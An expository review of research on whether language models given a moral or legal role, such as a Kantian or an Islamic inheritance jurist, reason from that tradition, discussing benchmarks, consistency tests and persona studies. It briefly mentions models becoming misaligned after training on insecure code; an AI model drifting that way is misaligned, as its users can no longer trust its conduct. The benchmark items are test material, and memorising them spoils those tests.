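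Kierans and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A single model generated the reference set, the judge and a human rater agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and there were no scores from human experts for comparison. They also say that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case. In their test, someone else has already chosen the premises or the conclusion, and the argument is in an encyclopedia that the models have very probably read, so the facsimile problem remains. A Kantian facing the diary case has to work out which facts matter and which principle covers them before there is an argument to complete.

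## Islamic inheritance law and other traditions with determinate answers

Islamic inheritance law leaves far less room for disagreement than the dilemmas in MoReBench. Jurists work out each surviving relative's share using rules drawn from the Quran, the Prophet's example and later legal interpretation. In most cases, two jurists of the same school will arrive at the same fractions, so a tester can check a model's answer by calculating the shares. There are also far too many possible combinations of relatives for a model to have memorised an answer for each one.

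### Dividing an estate

Jurists first remove any relative whom a closer relative excludes. A son, for example, excludes the deceased's brothers. Some of the remaining heirs receive fixed shares, which depend on who else is alive. A widow gets a quarter of the estate, or an eighth if her husband left children. The rest goes to heirs called residuaries. Sons are residuaries, and so are daughters when there is a son. Each son then takes twice a daughter's share.

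Fixed shares can add up to more than the whole estate. Suppose a man leaves $216,000, and his wife, father, mother, four daughters and brother survive him. The brother inherits nothing because the father is alive.

| Heir | Fixed share | In 24ths | After reduction | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 3 | 3/27 | $24,000 |
| Father | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | $32,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | $32,000 |
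| Four daughters together | 2/3 | 16 | 16/27 | $128,000 |
| Total | | 27 | 27/27 | $216,000 |

The fixed shares come to 27/24 of the estate, or $243,000. Jurists therefore reduce the shares proportionally (*'awl*). They divide the estate into 27 parts instead of 24 and give each heir the same number of parts as before, so the widow's eighth becomes a ninth. Under *'awl*, an heir with fixed share sᵢ receives sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) of the estate.

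The opposite adjustment applies when part of the estate is left over and no residuary heir exists to take it. If the only heirs are a mother (1/6) and one daughter (1/2), they divide the remaining third in proportion to their shares, so the mother ends up with 1/4 and the daughter with 3/4.

Small changes to the family work like the variants of the diary case. If the brother had died first, nothing would change. With one daughter instead of four, the fixed shares would add up to 23/24, and the father would take the remaining 1/24 as residuary. If one of the four daughters were a son, the children would divide the 13/24 left after the other heirs' shares, and no shares would need to be reduced. A model couldn't get all of these cases right by relying on a slogan such as "reduce the shares in large families" or on a default preference for treating sons and daughters equally.

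### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, based on religious opinions from the website IslamWeb. The Arabic prompt described the task and asked for a choice and a justification, but didn't assign a role.

| Model | Easier half (% correct) | Harder half (% correct) | All questions (% correct) |
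|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar 7B | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

The top two are reasoning models, and their scores barely fell on the harder questions. The middling scores are difficult to interpret because a system that only ranks the options by their relevance to the question, without working out any shares, scored 69.87%. Bekhouche, Sellam and colleagues (2025) entered that system in QIAS 2025, the competition the questions came from.

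Experts read the justifications for 40 correct answers and found that 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's misread the case or misapplied the law. Gemini's were consistently sound. In one case, LLaMA correctly gave four daughters two-thirds of an estate, but its explanation also gave half to the deceased's brothers and sister, which adds up to 7/6 of the estate. In another, it cited a saying of the Prophet that doesn't exist. In these answers, the models use a jurist's vocabulary and reach the right verdict without a valid argument for it.

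Bouchekif and colleagues also classified the errors that ALLaM, Fanar and LLaMA made on 142 questions that every model scoring below 50% had got wrong. Between 38 and 48% of each model's errors came from misapplying legal rules. Another 44 to 54% came from adjusting the shares, which includes reducing them proportionally and finding a denominator that gives each heir a whole number of parts. Simple arithmetic accounted for about 4%.

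The legal category doesn't separate missing knowledge of a rule from failure to apply a known rule. Fanar's answer gave a mother no share because the deceased had a son, although the Quran gives her a sixth in that situation. Fanar seems to have lacked the rule, but nobody tested this by asking it to state the rule separately. Arithmetic errors can also be hard to identify. ALLaM's answer gave a widow $6,000 as an eighth of $24,000, which the experts counted as a miscalculation. But $6,000 is a quarter, the correct share for a childless man's widow, and ALLaM's explanation treats the couple as childless although the question mentions a daughter. ALLaM may have misread the case and mixed up two rules.

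### Scoring each step

In *MAWARITH*, the same group (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had a role. They used an inheritance calculator to generate 12,500 estates and had experts in Islamic studies add explanations. They prompted the model to act as a jurist who specialises in inheritance law and follows the view of the majority of jurists. The prompt also includes a list of the relatives, because weaker models often misread Arabic kinship terms; some turned "four daughters of a son's son" into four granddaughters and a son.

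The model has to state who inherits, who is excluded, the initial shares, any adjustment and the final distribution. The overall score gives 30% of the weight each to identifying the heirs, their initial shares and the final distribution, and 10% to the type of adjustment. A stricter measure is the number of estates, out of 500, on which a model made no errors up to a given step.

| Model | Overall score (0 to 1) | Heirs right | Heirs and shares right | Adjustment also right |
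|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.901 | 390 | 373 | 372 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.437 | 122 | 59 | 55 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.391 | 108 | 26 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.390 | 74 | 26 | 25 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.368 | 64 | 36 | 33 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 0.328 | 44 | 12 | 11 |

Gemini scored 0.90, which corresponds to getting all three legal steps right on about 74% of the estates. Of its 128 failures, 110 happened at the first step, 17 at the shares and one at the adjustment. Since the prompt had already listed the relatives, most of the 110 were probably errors about which relatives exclude others from inheriting. Purely numerical errors at the end were rare for all the models.

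The other models mostly erred by counting too many people as heirs. Llama sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles when the deceased had a living son. Bouchekif and colleagues suspect that such models copy the outcome of the most similar case in their training data, or apply single rules without checking that the results fit together. They didn't test this explanation, but it matches the errors. If it is right, the models would be using stock legal phrases without understanding how the rules work together.

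The scoring is lenient about initial shares. It accepts any share within 0.1 of the correct one, where the whole estate is 1, so a model could give the mother a quarter instead of a sixth and lose no marks. The final distribution has the same threshold, but it isn't clear whether that means 0.1 of the estate or 0.1 percentage points. If it means 0.1 of the estate, a model could leave out the proportional reduction in the example above and still get full marks for the final distribution.

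*QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition that used this dataset, in which 16 teams took part and the best scored 0.935. Some of the best results are weak evidence of how a language model reasons by itself. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), by the winning team, describes a system that draws on 100,000 synthetic cases and checks the output automatically. The runner-up (0.931) used a language model only to extract the relatives from the text, and a conventional program applied the law. The third-placed team reached 0.916 by prompting alone. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model named in *QIAS 2026*, scored 0.84 with another team's prompt, below the older Gemini's 0.901. This suggests that the prompt and the input format matter a good deal.

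Gemini usually reached the right answer through the right intermediate steps, which is good evidence that it reasoned from inside the tradition. The results don't show that the assigned role caused this. Nobody tested it on the same estates without the sentence telling it that it was a jurist, and a model can infer from the rest of the prompt that it should apply Islamic law.

### Keeping to one school

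The four main Sunni schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, accept one another as legitimate, but they sometimes disagree. In *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic finance, the schools disagree significantly on 14.4% of the questions overall, including 8% of those about interest and 22% of those about obligatory alms. Both *MAWARITH* and *QIAS 2026* avoid such disagreements by following the majority opinion.

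Disagreements between schools are useful to a tester, since changing only the name of the school should sometimes change the verdict. One question in the 2025 inheritance test asked for the Maliki view on an intersex heir whose sex nobody can determine. Maliki jurists average the shares the heir would get as a man and as a woman. Gemini gave the Shafi'i view, under which each heir receives only the smaller of their two possible shares for now, and presented it as Maliki.

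Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison systematically in *Sacred or Synthetic?*. They asked for each school's ruling on 120 questions, mostly about worship, in both Arabic and English. These rulings can differ. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. GPT-4o did best in English, where 46% of its answers were fully correct, ranging from 56% for the Hanafi school to 37% for the Maliki. In Arabic, 28% of its answers were fully correct.

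Atif and colleagues think GPT-4o may have seen more Hanafi text in training. If so, it could have learned less about the other schools, or it could be attributing Hanafi rulings to them. They don't report how often GPT-4o gave the same ruling for all four schools on questions where the schools disagree, which would help to separate these explanations.

In a smaller experiment with 12 of the questions, the system prompt told the model it was a scholar of the named school. That is a proper role assignment, but the prompt also threatened the model with jail and urged it to say "I don't know" when unsure, so the effect of the role can't be separated from the effects of these other instructions. All the questions concern rulings recorded in an encyclopedia, so they test knowledge.

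A related test shows which school a model follows when nobody names one. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 800 questions without a system prompt. Each question had four options, each the correct ruling of a different school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. After correction for the number of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a significant preference. This is puzzling because 35.6% of 800 answers would be far above the 25% expected by chance, so GPT-5.1's figure may be based on fewer answers. On separate questions that did name a school, models sometimes gave another school's ruling, though Abdelaal and colleagues don't say how often.

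### New cases and other religions

Jurists also have to extend the law to cases that no rule mentions. One method is analogy (*qiyās*), in which they identify the reason behind a known ruling and apply that ruling wherever the same reason holds. The standard example extends the ban on wine to other drinks because they also intoxicate. Reasoning by analogy resembles what a Kantian does with an unfamiliar promise more closely than dividing an estate does.

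*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 13 kinds of task covering seven Sunni and Shia schools. The best of nine models answered 67.65% correctly. Models did better on the most complex tasks, including analogy, than on moderately difficult ones such as listing the conditions of a valid contract. Elmahjub and colleagues think this is because a model can get by with long, general answers to the complex questions, whereas a list of conditions exposes gaps in its knowledge, so they don't take the result as a sign of good reasoning. Six of the models also accepted false premises, which a competent jurist should notice, in more than 40% of the questions designed to test for this.

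The evidence on role assignment in other religions is weaker. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as, for example, a cultural Catholic, "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and counted which emotions the models attributed to each persona. This measures tone, and a model could produce a convincing pattern of emotions without being able to draw any conclusions from Catholic teaching. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) examines the default assistant, whose answers to everyday ethical questions rarely mention religion, averaging 0.084 on a scale of religious relevance from 0 to 1. A religious role could therefore change a model's vocabulary considerably.

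Inheritance could also provide a sharper comparison between religions. Suppose a man leaves $150,000 to two sons and a daughter. A model in the role of a Sunni jurist should give each son $60,000 and the daughter $30,000. In traditional Jewish law, a firstborn son takes a double portion and daughters inherit only if there are no sons, so a model in the role of a rabbinic judge should give the firstborn $100,000 and his brother $50,000. The daughter would inherit nothing, though she might have a claim to maintenance. A model that divided the money equally in both roles would be following neither law, even if it cited scripture.

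## Whether answers within one school survive rewording

Testers can calculate the right answer to an inheritance case, but not to most moral dilemmas. They can still run a consistency test, in which they restate a dilemma without changing anything relevant and check whether the model's verdict stays the same. A Kantian who thinks the prison guard must burn the diary, for example, should think so however the question is worded.

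Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. Suppose two versions of a case give a Kantian the same reasons, and a model in a Kantian role reaches opposite verdicts on them. At least one verdict didn't come from Kantian premises. If the verdicts agree, both may follow from Kantian premises, or the model may have some other habit that the rewording didn't affect. A program that answered "burn it" to every question would always pass. For this reason, the diary example combined an irrelevant change (the colour of the cover) with changes that should alter the verdict.

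A failure can also be due to chance, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If it gives one verdict with probability p and the opposite verdict otherwise, two runs with identical wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p = 0.9.

### Translating answers into logic

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions within deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They used three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and four scenarios:

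- A woman with late-stage dementia wakes every morning asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the shops.
- A library manager chooses between busy branches and equal funding for small ones.
- A hospital director funds palliative care for ten dying children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
- A manager must decide whether to dismiss a remorseful employee who has repeatedly broken the rules.

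Each prompt consisted of a scenario, a sentence in the spirit of one of the schools, and the question "Is this morally correct?" The sentence had three versions for each school and scenario, which made 36 prompts and produced 108 answers. Nokhiz and colleagues then compared each model's three answers for the same school and scenario in pairs, for a total of 108 pairs.

Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the long, hedged answers into modal logic so that they could be compared. Modal logic adds operators to ordinary logic for what is necessary or possible and, in one branch, for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. If *b* stands for "the guard burns the diary", then O(*b*) means that he must burn it, P(*b*) that he may, and F(*b*) that he must not. "He must burn it" contradicts "he may keep it", because P(not *b*) is equivalent to not-O(*b*), but "he may burn it" is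 compatible with "he may keep it". So a tester has to check whether an answer expresses an obligation or only a permission.

The table shows how many of the nine pairs in each cell (three per model) Nokhiz and colleagues counted as conflicts.

| Scenario | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to the mother | 7 (78%) | 1 (11%) | 0 |
| Library funding | 0 | 1 (11%) | 0 |
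| Hospital funding | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) | 2 (22%) |
| Dismissal | 0 | 3 (33%) | 1 (11%) |
| All 36 pairs | 9 (25%) | 7 (19%) | 3 (8%) |

The headline contradiction rate in *Incoherent by Design?*, up to 78%, comes from seven pairs in one scenario under one school. The average for deontology was 25%. Nokhiz and colleagues report averages of 22% for utilitarianism and 13.75% for virtue ethics, but the entries in their tables average 19% and 8%.

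Llama accounts for ten of the 19 conflicts, GPT-OSS for five and Mistral for four. Mistral's low count is weak evidence of consistency, because most of its answers conclude that the matter depends on one's values or calls for careful balancing, and such noncommittal answers rarely contradict each other.

### Conflicts that come from the translation

Llama's three answers about the mother produced three of the seven conflicts behind this scenario's 78% rate. In the first answer, whether the lie is right depends on motivations and consequences. In the second, it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects, and in the third, on motivations and the mother's needs. Nokhiz and colleagues translated each "depends on" as "if and only if", which turns three vague remarks into three rival definitions of moral correctness. They counted the first two answers as a conflict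 because the two conditions are "not semantically identical". But someone who says that a picnic depends on the weather, and later that it depends on who can come, hasn't contradicted herself. Without Llama's three conflicts, the rate for this scenario falls to 44% and the deontology average to 17%.

Mistral's two conflicts in the same scenario are nearly as weak. In one answer it called the mother's right to the truth essential, and in another it wrote more cautiously that telling the truth "may be seen as an ethical duty", but both can be true. In the other conflict, one answer asserted a universal duty not to deceive, and another claimed that the morality of the lie depends on individual values. The first of these answers had also ended by appealing to individual values.

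GPT-OSS contradicted itself about Kantian ethics. It wrote in its first answer that a strict Kantian ethic condemns any lie. In its third, it wrote that Kantian ethics allows this lie, because the mother can no longer process the truth and the duty to preserve her dignity can override honesty. Kant took the strict view and some later Kantians have not, so either position is defensible, but a single reasoner can't consistently hold both. GPT-OSS defended the lie in all three answers even though its account of Kantian ethics changed, which suggests that its verdict didn't rest on Kantian ethics.

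Its answers to the utilitarian prompts make this more likely. One prompt added that telling the truth would cause a devastating drop in the mother's well-being just for the sake of accuracy. That is a very strong utilitarian case for lying, but GPT-OSS replied that telling the truth was preferable. It also rejected the lie in a second utilitarian version, which added that she might find out. So GPT-OSS supported the lie when the prompts were about duty and mostly opposed it when they were about welfare, roughly the reverse of what the two schools would lead one to expect. Nokhiz and colleagues compared answers only within a school, so their rates don't capture this reversal.

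The translation can also hide a conflict. Under virtue ethics, GPT-OSS wrote in one answer that most ethical traditions would advise against outright deception, and in another that a compassionate lie can be morally justified. Nokhiz and colleagues recorded no conflict because the translation had made the first judgment conditional on applying "most ethical traditions", so it didn't formally contradict the second.

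### Wordings that change the case

Many of the prompt versions that Nokhiz and colleagues describe as differing only in surface phrasing, three for each prompt, also differ in substance. In the dementia scenario, one deontological version presents lying as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth, while another presents telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A deontologist who accepts the questioner's account of the duties could reasonably answer these differently. This only partly excuses a model that changes its answer, since a careful deontologist would have thought of the second duty without a reminder.

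The library scenario is a clearer example because its versions supply different facts. In one utilitarian version, funding small rural branches produces a large benefit that outweighs the added convenience for city users. In another, equal funding overwhelms the busy branches and reduces total citywide library use. A utilitarian should therefore be more favourable to the small branches in the first case than in the second. Llama called funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct" in the first case, and wrote in the second that favouring the busy branches could be justifiable. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a contradiction, after translating the first judgment as an obligation. If Llama meant only that each policy was permissible, the two judgments would be consistent even if the facts were the same.

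The dismissal scenario has a similar problem. GPT-OSS accepted an exception for the employee when the prompt mentioned financial ruin for the family, but favoured dismissal when it mentioned a possible breakdown of discipline. Each prompt drew attention to a different consequence, and a utilitarian has to weigh both without knowing how large either is.

The closing question, "Is this morally correct?", is also ambiguous. It sometimes follows a sentence about lying and sometimes one about telling the truth, so "this" can refer to opposite actions. "This" could also refer to the sentence's claim rather than the action.

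The main limitation for the question of role assignment is that the models had no assigned role. Nokhiz and colleagues avoided naming the schools so that the labels wouldn't guide the answers. The models therefore responded as general advisers with no duty to stay within one theory, and GPT-OSS often went through Kantian, utilitarian and virtue-ethical views in a single answer. We can't tell from these results how consistent the same models would be if someone told them to answer as a Kantian.

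Some real reversals remain, most clearly in Llama's answers about the hospital. Under deontology, Llama wrote in one answer that funding the children's wing disregards the inherent value of human life, and in another that funding it respects the children's inherent dignity and worth. Under utilitarianism, it called the same choice questionable in one answer and morally correct in another. In all four answers, Llama argued against the option that the added sentence favoured. It may have been supplying the other side of the argument, which AI assistants often do for reasons unrelated to either theory.

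Llama also used the word "utilitarian" without the idea behind it when it described funding the wing as "a utilitarian calculus that sacrifices the greater good". A utilitarian could defend the wing by arguing that the children's suffering outweighs the lives saved, but not while conceding that it sacrifices the greater good.

These examples show that small models can reverse a moral judgment when the question changes slightly, but the examples aren't a reliable measure of how often this happens. Nokhiz and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each model, so some of the reversals may be chance. The models they tested have between 7 and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

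### The same quarrel told by someone else

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) avoids several of these problems with a much larger experiment, although it doesn't assign the models a school either. It takes 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, and they could also ask for more information. Each model judged each conflict in its original wording three times, and the most common verdict became the baseline.

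Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather or removing a sentence. Six added or changed a line to influence the verdict, for example by mentioning that friends had taken the narrator's side. Of the last two, one retold the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. The models made 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts and 35,268 of the originals.

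The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed. The first column is the percentage of posts on which a model's three runs of the original didn't all agree. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 original posts, in which the researchers moved the judging instructions from the user's message to the system prompt.

| Model | Identical runs | Surface edits | Persuasive lines | Point of view | Instructions moved |
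|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 39.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 21.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.5 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. That fits the averages, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after surface edits nearly twice as often as its three runs disagreed. The comparison also makes the models look slightly more stable than they are. The first column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the others count how often one new verdict differs from the most common earlier one, which would happen less often by chance alone.

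The effect of point of view is too large to be chance. Retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and the first-person rewrite changed 21.3%. It is harder to say how many of these changes were mistakes, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly change how deliberate an action seems or how close the people are. They also adapted the judging instructions to each story's format, so part of the effect may come from the instructions.

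Most of the changed verdicts (58%) altered whether the narrator was to blame at all. Verdicts changed mostly where blame was already unclear. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

In one of these unclear cases, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

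Whether that change was a mistake depends on the moral theory. An act utilitarian shouldn't care how confident the man sounds unless his confidence affects someone's welfare. An Aristotelian might take the sentence as slight evidence about his character. If someone repeated the experiment with assigned roles, the sentence should therefore matter more in the Aristotelian role than in the utilitarian one. The change to the third person should make little difference to a Kantian or a utilitarian, since both theories are impartial between the narrator and everyone else.

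Such an experiment would need to control for the format of the prompt, because a role instruction usually goes in the system prompt. Moving the same instructions there changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts across the four models. When the models received the post without instructions, 55% of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% in the larger sample used for these format tests. A researcher who compared Kantian instructions with no instructions could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the Kantian content.

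### Consistency by repetition

Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally consistent in Fukui's *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), but perhaps for quite different reasons. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, ran more than 600 simulations with four models. In each one, ten copies of a model talked as a group for up to 16 turns while a scripted facilitator put them under increasing pressure, including sexual pressure and threats of exclusion. The copies could speak publicly, whisper to one another and write a private monologue.

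The system prompts contained either no ethical instruction, a short list of rules, the same rules with reasons, or a description of the model as thoughtful and empathetic. None names a moral school, though the "virtue" version tells the model to trust its own ethical judgment, which is loosely Aristotelian.

To measure consistency, Fukui classified the main value behind a copy's response to each dilemma, such as protecting autonomy or complying with authority. The consistency score is the proportion of dilemma pairs in which that value was the same. If a copy protected autonomy in three of four dilemmas and complied with authority in the other, three of the six pairs would match and the score would be 0.5. A separate deliberation score counts words and phrases that suggest reasoning, such as "if … then", "from her perspective" and "another option".

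| Model | Consistency (Japanese / English) | Deliberation (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.41 / 0.39 | 9.4 / 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 45.3 / 43.7 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.27 / 0.37 | 40.2 / 39.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 / 0.30 | 7.9 / 4.0 |

Fukui interprets Sonnet as applying principles and Llama as repeating a formula. In one Japanese simulation, a copy of Llama wrote that the topic made it uncomfortable but that it had to follow the rules. The other copies that wrote monologues at that point wrote much the same. Fukui compares this to prisoners who recite the language of a treatment programme without changing.

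The example from GPT-4o mini is more extreme. When the facilitator demanded sexual details, its copies discussed art supplies, and they never acknowledged the topic during the simulation. Although the model's average was the lowest of the four, Fukui rated that run's consistency as high, so a model can get a high rating while ignoring every dilemma.

The evidence that Llama was repeating itself is weaker than the label implies. The consistency score measures whether one copy repeats itself across dilemmas, not whether several copies give the same response at one moment. Fukui acknowledges that the interpretation depends on the deliberation score, which is crude. It counts the word "but" as a sign of deliberation, and longer answers have more room for such words. Sonnet wrote about 112,000 characters per copy in English, and Fukui had no comparable figures for Llama. The consistency scores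 are also low in absolute terms. If a model chose at random among three values, a third of the pairs would match. And since the dilemmas differed, a principled agent could have good reasons to put a different value first in each.

Fukui also measured how much the models reused the wording of their ethical instructions. GPT-4o mini reused the most in nearly every condition, yet it had the lowest deliberation scores. Across the 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, the correlation between reuse and deliberation was slightly negative (r = −0.16) and could easily have arisen by chance. That is too few combinations to rule out a connection, but the result gives no reason to treat fluent use of ethical vocabulary as a sign of reasoning.

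Instability isn't a sign that reasoning is absent either, since a model could waver because it is weighing a hard case, or always give the same Kantian verdict because it is reciting a slogan. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models with different prompt formats and found that 19.4% of their verdicts changed. In the three models with visible thinking traces, verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time when the model rechecked its judgment under all three formats, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. This is probably because harder dilemmas cause both more rechecking and more disagreement.

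## How much the role decides and how much the model's own default decides

Rewording tests keep the role fixed and change the question. Researchers can also keep the question fixed and change or remove the role. If a model gives the same verdict with a Kantian role as with no role, the role may have affected only the wording. If the verdicts differ by more than chance, the role affected the verdict too.

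Without an assigned role, a model still responds as the Assistant its developers trained, and the Assistant's moral leanings are the model's default. These tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show which features of the Assistant persist inside the model while it plays a role.

Most of the personas in this research are fictional characters, occupations or demographic profiles, not adherents of a moral tradition. The results are therefore good evidence of how much a role can change a model's moral answers in general, but weaker evidence of what happens when the model is assigned the role of a Kantian or a jurist.

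### Moral ratings under a hundred personas

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is a 30-question survey from moral psychology. Half the questions ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is right, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. The other half ask how much the respondent agrees with a statement, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Each answer is a number from 0 to 5, and averaging the answers gives scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

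Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, which they revised in 2026, gave this questionnaire to 15 models under 100 persona descriptions. Each model answered every question ten times in every persona. Let μ(p, q) be the average rating for persona *p* on question *q*, and σ(p, q) the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Moral robustness is

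R = 1 / (average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions)

and moral susceptibility is

S = average over questions of τ(q)

where τ(q) is the standard deviation of μ(p, q) across personas. Suppose a model rates the importance of authority at 4.5 on average as a soldier and 2.5 as an artist, and repeated ratings in either persona typically stray by 0.5. With only these two personas and one question, S would be 1 and R would be 2.

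| Family | Robustness R | Typical spread within a persona (1/R) | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92 to 108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 10 to 28 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.81 to 1.04 |
| GPT | 10 to 14 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Llama | 4.4 to 4.6 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3 to 4.1 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Grok | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

In every model, changing the persona moved the ratings more than repeating the question did. Robustness (R) varied 33-fold across models, but even the least robust models' ratings strayed by only about 0.3 of a point. Robustness also depends heavily on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1, and R grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

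In the revised version of *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), and size had no systematic effect. Neither family (p = 0.14) nor size (p = 0.15) had a significant effect on susceptibility. The 2025 abstract reported that larger models were clearly more susceptible, but only a weak trend remains in the revision.

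Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness and pre-training determines susceptibility. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Models from one company share both pre-training and post-training methods, and a non-significant result from 15 models doesn't rule out a family effect. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would test this more directly.

A shift in ratings shows that the role affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the role's reasons affect them. One persona raised the average authority score from 2.55 to 4.58 and the purity score from 1.95 to 4.40. A model could produce that shift by association, because some kinds of people often talk about authority and purity in its training text. The prompt also asked for the rating before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect the rating unless the model thought before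 answering.

Susceptibility doesn't measure accuracy either. A model that gave each persona an arbitrary but distinctive set of ratings would score very high. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente report that susceptibility rose sharply and robustness fell in models after further training on insecure code. They suspect those models were losing the ability to keep characters apart, so a rise in susceptibility may accompany worse role-play.

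### Values that persist across personas

In 2024, personas seemed to have little effect on models' answers. In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had seven models answer the same questionnaire, and a second one about personal values, under 200 randomly generated demographic profiles, such as a divorced Muslim farm manager born in Macao and living in Italy. On average, a model chose the same one of six options for a given question about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that models have an "inertia" that personas can't overcome, especially on questions of harm and fairness.

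They repeated the experiment with three separate sets of 200 personas, and the results correlated at about 0.99. This is their most striking figure, but it is weaker than it looks because it compares only the average answers of each set. Two random samples of 200 people would also produce very similar averages, however much the people in each sample disagreed. The 60% figure had no human comparison either, and most people probably do agree about hurting defenceless animals. A profile that lists someone's income and marital status also gives a model little reason to change its answer about that.

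Costa and colleagues found substantial differences between individual personas, so the strong version of the inertia claim doesn't hold for newer models. Part of the claim still holds, because personas moved the fairness ratings less than the ratings overall in all 15 models, and moved the harm ratings less in 13. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since the models already rated both above 4 out of 5 on average without a persona.

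In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) examined which persona traits affect models' judgments about actual disputes. They selected 131 conflicts on which human judges had split evenly, from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Four models rated who was more to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the others), under 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, political ideology and personality.

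Ideology and personality had the largest effects, while social class had no significant effect. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. But GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona and stayed below 3 in every persona group, so the personas changed how much it blamed the author on average but not which side it blamed more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also stayed below 3 throughout. Qwen3 more often blamed the others.

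The personality effect comes partly from the model following instructions. The description for low agreeableness, for example, told the model that it was immoral and selfish. Political ideology is closer to a moral tradition, since the model has to work out for itself how an authoritarian would judge a quarrel between flatmates. The averages can't show whether it worked this out or just became harsher in every case.

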